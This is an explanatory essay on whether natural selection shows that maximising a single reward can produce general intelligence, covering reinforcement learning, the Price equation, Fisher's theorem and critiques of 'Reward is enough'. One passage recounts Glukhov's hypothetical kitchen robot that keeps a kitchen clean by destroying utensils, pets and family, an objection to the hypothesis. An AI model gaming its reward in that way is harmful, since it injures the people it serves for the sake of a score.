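# Natural selection as a precedent for reward maximization producing general intelligence

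## What natural selection and reward learning are

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable variants differ in how many offspring they leave. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858, and biologists still use it to explain how eyes, wings and brains arose without a designer. Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward, where reward is a number the program receives at each step. Both processes produce variation and build on what succeeds, and people often describe each as maximising a single quantity, which is reproductive success for natural selection and total reward for reinforcement learning.

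Natural selection produced human minds, and some researchers see this as a reason to expect general intelligence from an artificial agent that maximises one reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known statement of that expectation, the hypothesis that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward.

### Natural selection

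Darwin used wolves as one example of natural selection. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, and their cubs tend to have long legs too. Other things being equal, each generation contains a larger share of long-legged wolves than the one before. Competition is unavoidable because any population, even one of slow-breeding elephants, would grow without limit if nothing checked it. Hunger, predators and disease keep numbers down, and only some of the animals that could breed ever do.

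The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, in a formulation that Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) calls perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin's 1978 version, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry, requires that individuals of a species differ from one another (variation), that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). If any one of these is missing, selection on leg length stops. If all wolves have equally long legs, there is no longer-legged variant to spread. If leg length depends only on how well a wolf ate as a cub, long-legged wolves may raise more cubs, but those cubs won't inherit the long legs. And if the prey is so slow that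 any wolf can catch it, long legs will become more or less common only by chance.

The conditions are a good guide but a slightly imperfect definition, because some populations meet all three and still do not change. For instance, if animals with one copy each of two versions of a gene outbreed animals with two copies of either, both versions persist at a steady ratio. The conditions also leave out the source of variation, which is ultimately mutation, meaning errors in the copying of genes. Sexual reproduction then reshuffles the results, and selection acts on whatever variants arise.

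Fitness is the expected reproductive success of an organism or variant in its environment. The word "expected" matters. If fitness were simply the number of offspring an animal actually had, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, an objection that critics of Darwin have raised for well over a century. Most philosophers of biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, answer it by treating fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break, and a very fit wolf can die in a rockfall before its first litter. For calculation, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give a standard measure: the expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle. (It is one measure among several, as their title suggests.)

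If a population reproduces asexually and is half variant A, with a fitness of 1.1, and half variant B, with a fitness of 1.0, then A contributes 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 to the next generation and B contributes 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50, for a total of 1.05. A's new share is 0.55/1.05, or about 52.4%. Only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters here. With fitnesses of 2.2 and 2.0, the population would slightly more than double, but A's share would still be 52.4%. The gain compounds over generations. If the fitnesses stay constant, A makes up 54.8% of the population after two generations, 72% after ten and more than 99% after fifty.

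Selection can run faster in real cases. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* describes a macaque infected with a laboratory relative of HIV. Researchers began treating the animal with an antiviral drug twelve weeks after infection. A drug-resistant mutant that was undetectable in week 13 had taken over the whole virus population by week 20. If the mutant was one of 150,000 viruses when treatment began and reached 65% of the population by week 16, with a new generation about every day, then it left roughly 1.6 descendants per generation for every one that the original type left.

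Chance interferes with this process, especially while a variant is rare. Smith and colleagues recount the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's classic result that, under simple assumptions, a new mutation with a small advantage *s* escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2*s*. A mutation that raises fitness by 1% therefore has only about a 2% chance of establishing itself. Biologists call such random change in the make-up of a population drift, and it occurs in every natural population.

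### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also gives the agent an internal state, a running summary of its past that it updates with every observation and feeds to the policy. Silver and colleagues draw the agent's boundary so tightly that even a robot's body, sensors and motors belong to the environment.

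The agent's task is to maximise cumulative reward, which can mean the sum over a fixed number of steps, the average per step, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 0.35 times as much (0.9¹⁰). Because the goal is cumulative reward, an agent may do well to accept a poor reward now to reach a better position later.

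A learner with two levers shows the basic mechanism. The left lever delivers a food pellet on 30% of pulls and the right lever on 60%, but the learner does not know this. It tracks the average number of pellets each lever has delivered per pull, with both averages starting at zero, and pulls the lever with the higher average. If the first pull is on the left and delivers a pellet, the left average becomes 1. If the next two pulls on the left deliver nothing, the average drops to one third. An average that includes a pellet can never fall back to zero, so the left average will always be higher than the right, and the learner will keep pulling the left lever forever, collecting about 300 pellets per thousand pulls.

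A small change to the rule fixes this. On one pull in ten, the learner ignores its averages and picks a lever at random. Through these random pulls, it eventually finds that the right lever gives more pellets, and from then on it pulls that lever 95% of the time (nine pulls in ten by preference, plus half of the random ones). It now gets about 585 pellets per thousand pulls. Reward alone changed the policy, without anyone telling the learner which lever was better. The drawback is that some pulls still go to the worse lever, and how much to explore in this way is a standing problem in the field.

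The levers are also an easy case because each pellet directly follows the pull that earned it. Silver and colleagues describe the reward for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess, as zero until the last move of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This makes it harder to tell which of the many earlier moves deserved the credit. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions or components caused a later success or failure. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They add that researchers still understand the mathematical nature of credit poorly.

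Experience is usually the scarce resource in learning. A more sample-efficient learner needs less experience to reach a given level of skill, but the amount needed also depends on the problem. Telling a lever that pays out 60% of the time from one that pays out 30% of the time, with reasonable confidence, takes about twenty pulls of each. If the worse lever paid out 57% of the time, it would take about two thousand pulls of each, because a gap one tenth the size requires roughly a hundred times the data. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency for agents that learn from reward. They write that how quickly abilities appear will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the biases built into the learner.

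Those built-in biases are part of the learner's prior, which is whatever structure or knowledge it has before its own experience begins. In the lever problem, the two starting averages are a prior, and a learner that began with the right lever at 0.6 and the left at 0.3 would need no exploration. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle that may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn what lions do. A prior can also be a readiness to learn something in particular. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of place cells, neurons that tend to fire when an animal is in one particular spot. Animals are born with the tendency to form these cells, but they have to learn the map that the cells make up for a particular burrow or street.

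General intelligence is the ability to achieve many different goals flexibly in different contexts. A person can cross a lake by swimming, rowing or waiting for it to freeze, and can also settle a quarrel or learn sign language. Superhuman play at Go does not meet this definition by itself.

### Learning within a life and across generations

Two processes help shape an animal's behaviour. Natural selection shaped the body and brain it starts with over many generations, and learning from experience changes its behaviour over hours or years. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the fast process of learning the inner loop and the slower process of learning about learning the outer loop. Applied to animals, the inner loop is learning within one lifetime, and the outer loop is natural selection across generations. For an artificial system, the inner loop is learning within one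 run, and the outer loop is whatever adjusts the learner between runs.

The levers can illustrate both loops at once. Suppose there is a large population of lever-pullers, each of which lives for a thousand pulls and leaves offspring in proportion to the pellets it collects. Offspring inherit, with small copying errors, how often to explore at random and what average reward to assume from each lever at birth. They do not inherit what their parents learned about the levers. If a coin toss decides which lever is better in each generation, an inherited preference for the right-hand lever helps in some generations and hurts in others, and the lineages that prosper are those that explore enough to find the better lever. If the right-hand lever has instead been better for ten thousand generations, the outer loop turns this stable fact into a prior, because learners that expect it from birth outbreed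 learners that have to discover it, and exploration becomes a waste of pulls.

Engineers have built systems on this plan. In *Evolving Reservoirs for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the outer loop adjusts the large-scale settings of a neural network, and the inner loop trains reinforcement-learning agents equipped with that network. The outer loop, which the paper compares to evolution, scores each group of settings by the agents' average performance across a range of environments, so it optimises for agents that learn well whatever the environment.

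An inner loop can learn very quickly once an outer loop has prepared it well. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compared two kinds of learner on a version of the lever problem in which the best choice depends on a cue. Networks that an outer loop had already configured for such problems were sample-efficient, while ordinary reinforcement learners were not. Early in the outer loop, what the network learned under one cue still interfered with what it learned under another, and this interference was overcome only gradually, with further rounds. Counting only the experience such a learner needs in its inner loop leaves out the experience that went into the outer one, just as counting only a child's experience leaves out that of its ancestors.

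Two loops are a simplification, and Wang describes three nested levels in nature. Evolution supplies very general structure, such as an intuitive grasp of how objects move. Learning over a lifetime adds the structure of families of tasks, such as how to find one's way around cities. The fastest level handles the current case, such as finding a particular restaurant in an unfamiliar town. Wang also recounts an early experiment with monkeys that illustrates the middle level. Every six trials, the experimenters brought out two new objects, only one of which hid a reward. The best policy is to guess on the first trial, then stay with that object if it hid the reward or switch if it did not, which earns 5.5 rewards out of 6 on average. The monkeys learned this policy only after long practice with many pairs of objects.

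The loops also influence each other. Lessons learned in a lifetime do not pass directly into the genes, but learning can influence genetic evolution indirectly through the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. If every generation has to learn the same useful behaviour, individuals born closer to that behaviour have an advantage, and over time more of it becomes innate. According to *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021), this lets evolution reach forms it would have been unlikely to find alone. It also makes lifetime learning faster and more reliable, but somewhat less flexible.

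The table sets natural selection, as the outer loop, beside a single agent that learns from reward.

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No one sets one; variants with higher fitness tend to spread | Cumulative reward, as the reward signal defines it |
| What varies | Heritable traits, through mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Actions, as the agent tries alternatives |
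| What persists | Variants whose carriers leave more offspring | A policy that leans towards actions that brought more reward |
| When feedback arrives | Over a whole life cycle, as surviving offspring | At every step, though the reward may stay at zero until a task ends |

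## The argument from evolution to reward, premise by premise

*Reward is enough* discusses natural selection in only a few sentences. Most of the paper defends a broader claim about what any agent, animal or machine, needs to collect a lot of reward in a complicated world, and the remarks on evolution depend on that claim.

### One reward, many abilities

Researchers in artificial intelligence have usually given each ability its own goal, such as labelling objects correctly for perception, parsing sentences or predicting words for language, and finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence. Silver and colleagues propose that an agent could acquire all these abilities while pursuing a different goal. In their main example, a squirrel is rewarded only for satiation, but to avoid hunger it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the hiding places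 and bluff other squirrels that might steal from them.

Silver and colleagues hypothesize that simple rewards, chosen with no thought of intelligence, would produce intelligent behaviour. The claim would be trivial if it allowed rewards tailored to particular behaviours, since they concede that a suitable reward can in principle induce any behaviour. An engineer can get grammatical sentences, for example, by rewarding a program for each one. As an example of a simple reward, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent may need to understand how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape stone, or found a pebble-collecting corporation.

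On this view, the abilities come mostly from the environment. A squirrel that maximised its survival time, or its number of offspring, would still have to see, climb and manipulate nuts in wind and snow. Silver and colleagues therefore suggest that the path to general intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward. They write that rich environments "demand" abilities, meaning that an agent without them cannot get as much reward as an agent with them. They extend the point to general intelligence by considering how varied a single life can be. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, might hunt or farm, and might go blind or live through a plague of locusts. No brain could hold in advance everything these lives would require, so a successful agent has to adapt as it goes.

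Sutton had earlier proposed a "reward hypothesis", which is easy to confuse with this one. It holds that we can express any goal as maximising cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which that is true, and distinguishes it from the claim that pursuing one reward produces many abilities. Even if rewards can express every goal perfectly, an agent trained to maximise one could still be unintelligent.

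The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns what a good reward maximiser would be able to do, whatever its inner workings, even if it used an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton said that he considers reward enough for the problem, "not for the solution". On the solution, *Reward is enough* separately conjectures that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence.

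Silver and colleagues cite as evidence AlphaZero, programs that learned to recognise objects and navigate by maximising their scores in Atari games, and robots that learned to separate and regrasp objects because successful grips earned reward. They acknowledge that these settings are far narrower than the natural world. They offer no guarantee of sample efficiency and note that one can construct environments in which learning fails. In response to the concern that a single reward number per step is too little to learn from, they say that an agent can also learn by predicting its observations and future rewards, and by watching other agents.

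### What the paper says about evolution

Silver and colleagues consider what else, apart from reward maximisation, could be enough for intelligence, and evolution is one of their candidates, along with prediction and the imitation of human data. They write that, at an abstract level, we can understand evolution as maximising fitness, measured by individual reproductive success, through a population-based mechanism such as mutation and crossover (the reshuffling of genes). In their framework, reproductive success is "one possible reward signal" that has driven the emergence of natural intelligence. Artificial agents may have other goals and use other methods, so they may develop very different forms of intelligence.

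They also give evolution and learning different roles. Fitness maximisation may explain the brain a baby starts with. Trial-and-error learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how that brain develops the abilities of an adult, still in the service of fitness. An intrinsic reward is one generated inside the agent, such as pleasure at eating.

The paper uses evolution modestly, as something the hypothesis can accommodate, and never calls it proof. Others have relied on it more heavily. In the AIhub interview, Sutton cited evolution alongside AlphaZero as a case in which a simple goal leads to enormous complexity, and added that "we should be used to that". TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) called natural evolution proof that the hypothesis is scientifically valid, then discussed practical obstacles such as the computing power needed to simulate the early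 Earth.

### Five premises and three conclusions

Written out in full, the argument from evolution to reward needs at least five premises:

1. Natural selection has a single objective, reproductive success.
2. Natural selection produced general intelligence, at least in humans.
3. It did so because the environment demanded general intelligence: organisms that had more of it reproduced more.
4. Fitness is like a reward in the respects that matter.
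5. Other rewards, maximised by other methods, could have the same effect.

Few people doubt that natural selection produced the human brain, but it is less clear how much of human intelligence comes from the brain itself and how much from culture. Interviewing Sutton in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic involve too many steps for anyone to reason out alone. People copied them from their elders and made small improvements over many generations. Sutton agreed, but called this a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning, and said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. If he underestimates culture, natural selection produced only part of the intelligence attributed to it in the argument, and an agent with the right reward but no culture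 to learn from might stop well short of general intelligence.

Critics object to the comparison between fitness and reward for different reasons. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, accepts that evolution cannot work without reproduction but denies that reproduction is its objective. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats evolution as goal-directed, but not in the sense of maximising a reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects that intelligence requires weighing several conflicting objectives.

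The premise that other rewards and methods could also produce general intelligence is supported by the thought experiments about squirrels and pebbles, and by programs such as AlphaZero. Natural selection is one process with at most one objective, so it doesn't directly support this premise.

People draw at least three conclusions from this material, and they differ greatly in strength.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
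|---|---|
| General intelligence can arise without a designer | Natural selection produced it by ordinary physical means |
| A single objective suffices | Selection had one objective, and general intelligence arose because the environment demanded it. For artificial agents, also: fitness is like a reward, and other rewards and methods could do the same |
| Reward learning is a practicable way to build general intelligence | All five premises, and an affordable cost in experience and computation |

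The claim that general intelligence can arise without a designer doesn't depend on how many objectives natural selection has, but the claim that a single objective is enough to produce it fails if selection has several objectives or none. The second claim also fails if intelligence appeared by accident while selection was favouring something else, because the objective would not have been enough without the accident.

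None of the five premises limits the resources reward learning would need, so even together they do not show that it is practicable. A method can be certain to succeed and still need too many resources to be useful. For example, testing every possible computer program one million bits long would eventually find an intelligent one, if any program of that length is intelligent, but there are 2^1,000,000 programs to test. Natural selection is far less wasteful than that, but its success still does not show that we could repeat it. Silver and colleagues respect this distinction by presenting the success of learning agents as a conjecture.

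### The older argument that AI is feasible

Long before *Reward is enough*, researchers used evolution to argue that human-level AI was possible. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, pointed out that considerable intelligence had evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans had only a primitive nerve net. An octopus's brain forms a ring around its oesophagus, yet one octopus, filmed with a corked fishbowl that had a lobster inside, eventually wrapped three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. Birds are more closely related to humans, but they do some kinds of learning in forebrain regions that mammals lack.

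Moravec wrote that because evolution had produced intelligence several times under tight constraints, we should have "great confidence that we can achieve the same" about as quickly as we have achieved other technologies. He compared this to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

The comparison is a good one, but it also shows the argument's limit. Birds proved that flight was possible, but aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine need not work the way the natural example does. Moravec did not propose copying evolution's objective. He thought the main obstacle was computing power, and estimated that the machines of his day were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system.

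In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) put the argument in two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then we can produce human-level AI before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and he excluded cases in which a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the work. The reasoning behind the second premise is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should in principle be able to do it much faster.

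Chalmers considered the objections that evolution had supernatural help, an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. He proposed tightening both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the inference from evolution to engineering more plausible, and shifts the disagreement to whether evolution worked that way.

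The most serious of these worries is that intelligence may have evolved by luck. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), point out that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however improbable that was. One case is still enough to show that intelligence can arise without a designer. Chalmers's claim that we can build it before long is more vulnerable to this objection, because it depends on intelligence not having been too hard for evolution to produce.

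Neither version of the argument gives reward a special role. Chalmers wrote that his argument does not show how AI will first be attained. He listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes, and doubted only that direct programming would succeed. Someone could accept what he and Moravec said about evolution and still think an agent maximising a single reward would never become generally intelligent.

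### Explaining intelligence after the fact

To conclude that a single objective is sufficient to produce general intelligence, and not only that general intelligence is feasible, one has to show why it appeared. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat attacked this step in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He accused Silver and colleagues of supporting their thesis by repeatedly observing that the solutions to problems are consistent with someone having solved them.

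Part of his objection is that the argument is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them, then the claim that maximising reward produces intelligence explains no more than the claim by Molière's doctor that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton gave this objection some support when he told AIhub that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

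The hypothesis can survive this objection. Memory, language and object recognition are defined without reference to reward, so the claim that maximising satiation or pebbles would produce them is substantive. The only part that is true by definition is that a good reward maximiser is good at getting reward.

The charge of fitting a story to the outcome is harder to answer. Roitblat borrows it from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who in 1979 criticised colleagues for assuming that every trait must be an adaptation. Their best-known example is the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces where its arches meet. The spandrels carry fine decoration, but nobody chose the arches to make room for it, and the spaces were a by-product of the arches.

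"The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" also discusses an explanation of Aztec human sacrifice as a response to a shortage of meat. Other protein was available, and only privileged people, who already had enough to eat, ate the victims' limbs, which undermines an explanation that otherwise sounds reasonable. Similarly, selection might have favoured larger brains for some narrower purpose, and general intelligence, including the ability to do algebra, might have been a by-product.

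People often use "the environment demanded it" in a way that is compatible with any outcome. They infer that the human environment demanded intelligence because humans are intelligent, and that the oyster's did not because oysters aren't. Used this way, the claim predicts neither fact, and it becomes refutable only if someone says which environments demand which abilities before looking at which animals have them.

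The best reply is that this can be done in part. Moravec's independent lineages are some evidence of demand, since a pure accident is less likely to happen repeatedly in brains built on different plans. But they are evidence only for the moderate intelligence of octopuses and crows, and humans remain a single case. Artificial agents allow a cleaner test, because researchers can fix the reward, vary the richness of the environment and measure abilities that the reward doesn't specify. The hypothesis would be doubtful if agents in rich environments earned close to the maximum reward without those abilities, or if small changes in the reward eliminated them.

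Silver and colleagues describe something close to a small version of this test. The same algorithm that had learned Go also learned chess, and it learned to account for piece mobility and king safety although its only reward was the result of the game. This supports the hypothesis, but chess is a simple environment, and the result gives little indication of whether a richer one would produce language.

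A second difficulty with "demand" is that an environment demands an ability only if there is no easier way to get the same reward. Glukhov illustrates this with another example from the paper. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, and they infer that it must acquire perception, memory, language and enough social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family, and the kitchen would stay clean for ever. He adds that plants, which have no brains, are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass.

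Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that the robot's reward was badly chosen, or that destroying a household also takes some intelligence. They have a better answer for pebbles, because the number an agent could collect has no obvious limit and a clever collector would always gather more than a simple one.

But this concerns the agent that collects the most reward possible, and a learning agent starts with a worse policy and has to find its way to the best one. Suppose an agent can pick up 100 pebbles a day by hand, or spend thirty days learning to quarry, collecting nothing, and then make 10,000 a day. If it discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per day, a lifetime of picking by hand is worth 1,000 pebbles and the quarry is worth about 4,240. The best policy therefore includes learning to quarry, and in that sense the environment demands it. But a learner that tries quarrying for a day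 or two collects nothing and has no obvious reason to continue, because the environment doesn't reward the steps towards quarrying.

Natural selection faces the same problem, because it favours the existing variants that do better now. For evolution to support the hypothesis, partial intelligence must have helped organisms survive and reproduce often enough along the way, but the paper's examples mainly concern what a finished agent would need.

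Roitblat also complains that accounts of reward learning leave out what the designers put in. AlphaZero started with the rules of the game, a network that took a board position and produced probabilities for moves, and a method for searching the tree of possible continuations. It did not have to learn that it was playing a game or that players take turns. He argues that reward selects among the available options but cannot create them. For example, a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat.

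This objection is less damaging to the hypothesis than he supposes, because Silver and colleagues explicitly allow for innate knowledge, which comes from evolution in animals and from design in artificial agents. Evolution also had mutation to supply new variants, and a learning agent can combine simple actions into new behaviour. The objection is stronger against the claim that reward learning is practicable. If much of the difficulty is in finding a good starting structure, then someone has to engineer one or run a long search like the one that produced the brain.

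Silver and Sutton's own later account, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), gives reason for caution. They write that reinforcement learning mastered many games and other simulated tasks but did not extend to open-ended real-world problems. Models trained on human text achieved much greater breadth, and researchers largely set the older approach aside.

The simulators may have been too poor, in which case the hypothesis survives, but one could say the same after any failure. Silver and Sutton still expect learning from experience to become the dominant source of progress. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is building a learner with no pretraining, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin. Silver and Sutton are more guarded about whether a single reward is sufficient, and their 2025 paper says only that "there is an argument" for it.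 For practical systems, they propose combining many signals into a reward that users can adjust.

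## Whether natural selection maximises a single quantity

Ecologists often assume that natural selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists doubt it. They disagree partly about what "maximise" means. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* separates claims about the average fitness of a population from claims that individual organisms behave as though they were trying to maximise their own fitness. Either kind of claim can be about whether selection pushes fitness upwards or about whether fitness is at a maximum when evolution stops. These differ because fitness could rise steadily and still stop short of its maximum.

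In the most familiar picture, natural selection maximises a population's mean fitness. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to movement across an "adaptive landscape", in which height represents mean fitness and selection drives a population uphill to the nearest peak. If this picture were accurate, selection would closely resemble the algorithms engineers use to improve a score.

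### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives the change in the average of any trait over one generation:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, such as the length of a wolf's legs, and z̄ is the population average. Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to offspring. The number of offspring an individual leaves is w, with average w̄, and Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its offspring. E is an average over all parents, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with a high z tend to leave more offspring. The covariance term therefore measures selection, while E(w Δz) covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, including mutation.

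The equation is true of any population as a matter of arithmetic. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) derives it in a few lines from the rule for the change in a product. The equation alone does not imply that any quantity increases.

The trait can be fitness itself. If offspring have exactly their parents' fitness, the transmission term is zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so mean fitness changes by Var(w)/w̄. For an even mix of variants A and B, with fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0, the mean is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0025, so the mean should rise by about 0.0024. After selection, A's share is 52.4% and the mean is 1.0524, as expected. Because a variance is never negative, mean fitness cannot fall under these conditions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds that mean fitness can fall when there is mutation, unless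 mutation is very rare.

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a result for the harder case of sexual organisms whose genes interact, and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Many biologists took it as proof that mean fitness always rises. Fisher can hardly have meant that, since he constructed a counterexample himself, and Frank recounts that in 1941 he protested that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. Price found a reading in 1972 that makes the theorem exactly true. For separate generations, Birch writes it as:

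Δ_F W̄ = σ_A² / W̄

W̄ is mean fitness. The additive genetic variance, σ_A², is the part of the variation in fitness that one can predict by adding up a separate contribution from each gene an organism carries. Fisher called this contribution the gene's average effect, which is roughly how much fitness would change, on average, if a randomly chosen individual received one more copy of the gene. Δ_F W̄ is the change in mean fitness that the new gene frequencies would produce if every average effect stayed the same. (Fisher's own version has no division by W̄. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) explains that his form is correct for instantaneous growth rates but not for offspring per generation.)

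Average effects often change, and selection is one cause. Birch therefore denies that Δ_F W̄ measures what selection does to mean fitness. Frank is more sympathetic, and compares Fisher's method to isolating gravity from the friction that also affects a moving body. He sees no resolution between those who find this misleading and those who find it useful. But neither side thinks the theorem guarantees that mean fitness will rise.

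### How selection can lower the average

In the hawk–dove game, a standard model of animal conflict, selection alone can lower mean fitness. Two animals compete for a prize that adds 2 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and an injury reduces fitness by 4 units. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other animal attacks.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
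| A hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 1 |

Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages −1. Two doves split the prize, on average.

In a population of doves everyone earns 1, but a single hawk earns 2, so hawks spread. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. Hawks do better while p is below one half and doves do better above it, so selection takes the population to half hawks and half doves, where everyone earns 0.5. The mean payoff is 1 − 2p², so selection alone lowers it steadily from 1 to 0.5 as hawks spread, without mutation, chance or environmental change.

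This doesn't contradict Fisher's theorem. Suppose that the animals reproduce asexually, that each animal's number of offspring is one plus its payoff, and that a quarter of them are hawks. Hawks then have a fitness of 2.25 and doves 1.75, with a mean of 1.875. In the next generation, 30% are hawks. If each type had kept its old fitness, the mean would now be 1.9, a rise of 0.025, exactly as the theorem predicts. But because animals now meet hawks more often, a hawk's fitness falls to 2.1 and a dove's to 1.7, so the actual mean is 1.82. The more frequent encounters with hawks lower the mean by 0.08, more than three times the partial increase given by the theorem.

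Average fitness can fall because selection depends on relative fitness. Hawks take food from doves and injure other hawks, but the hawk strategy still spreads as long as hawks do better than doves. The best strategy also depends on how common each strategy is, so in Wright's terms the fitness landscape changes shape as the population moves across it.

Interactions between genes can have a similar effect. Birch cites a 1964 model by the statistician P. A. P. Moran in which fitness depends on two genes and mean fitness declines, even though no animal's fitness depends on what the others do. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm a child who inherits it with different ones. Sickle-cell anaemia is a simpler example of how inheritance can keep a population from its best state. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell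 gene do best, because they resist malaria without having the anaemia. But if everyone had one copy, a quarter of their children would have two copies and another quarter would have none.

### When evolution does optimise something

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, give an exact condition for selection to maximise something. They write ρ(X, E) for the long-run growth rate of a rare type with traits X in an environment E, where E includes all the other organisms. Evolution maximises some function of the traits if, and only if, there are functions ψ and φ such that:

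sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)]

The sign is positive if the type spreads and negative if it dies out. ψ gives each set of traits one score, and φ gives each environment one score for how easy it is to live in. The condition therefore requires a single ranking of types that holds in every environment the evolving population can create, however harsh or mild.

An earlier working paper, *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996), describes birds that compete for nest sites. To put numbers on it, suppose there are 100 sites, each for one breeding bird that reproduces asexually, and that half of all birds survive the winter. Birds that fail to get a site leave no offspring and drop out of the population. If each breeder raises three young, there are 400 birds in autumn and 200 in spring, so each has a one-in-two chance of a site. If a mutant raises four young, it and its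 young leave an average of 2.5 survivors in spring, so the mutants increase by 25% a year at first. Once they have replaced the original birds, 250 birds compete every spring and growth is back to zero.

In this example, evolution has maximised the number of young per breeder, because a bird that raises more young does better however crowded the sites are. It has not raised the population's long-term growth rate, and it has cut a bird's chance of getting a site to two in five. Metz and colleagues prove that whenever evolution maximises a score for traits, such as young per breeder, it also minimises a score for the quality of the environment, such as the chance of getting a site.

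Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that a population that neither dies out nor grows without limit has an average long-run growth rate of zero. This is true of both humans and bacteria, so if selection has been improving something, it can't be the average long-run growth rate.

The hawk–dove game fails the condition. A hawk can invade a population of doves, so its score would have to be higher than a dove's, but a dove can also invade a population of hawks, where it earns 0 and they earn −1. No pair of scores fits both facts. Gyllenberg and colleagues show that a single cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A also rules out any such score. Such cycles occur in nature, for example among male side-blotched lizards, whose three throat colours go with three mating strategies.

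Metz and colleagues call having such a maximisation principle "a rather special property", and suspect that it is common in published models because modellers have built it in, knowingly or not. It is harder to say how common it is in nature, since Rohr and Loeuille (2022) write that it remains unclear which biological situations the mathematical condition corresponds to. Sharper eyesight may well come close to meeting the condition, because seeing better is useful in many environments. Social abilities seem less likely to, because the value of bluffing, for example, depends on how easily others are fooled.

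Yet biologists who assume optimisation often make good predictions. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that a strategy no mutant can invade has the highest growth rate in the environment it creates, so a biologist who measures that environment in the field can work out the best strategy for it. The method works because the measurements already include the result of evolution, and it may fail to predict how a species will evolve after a change such as a new fishing policy.

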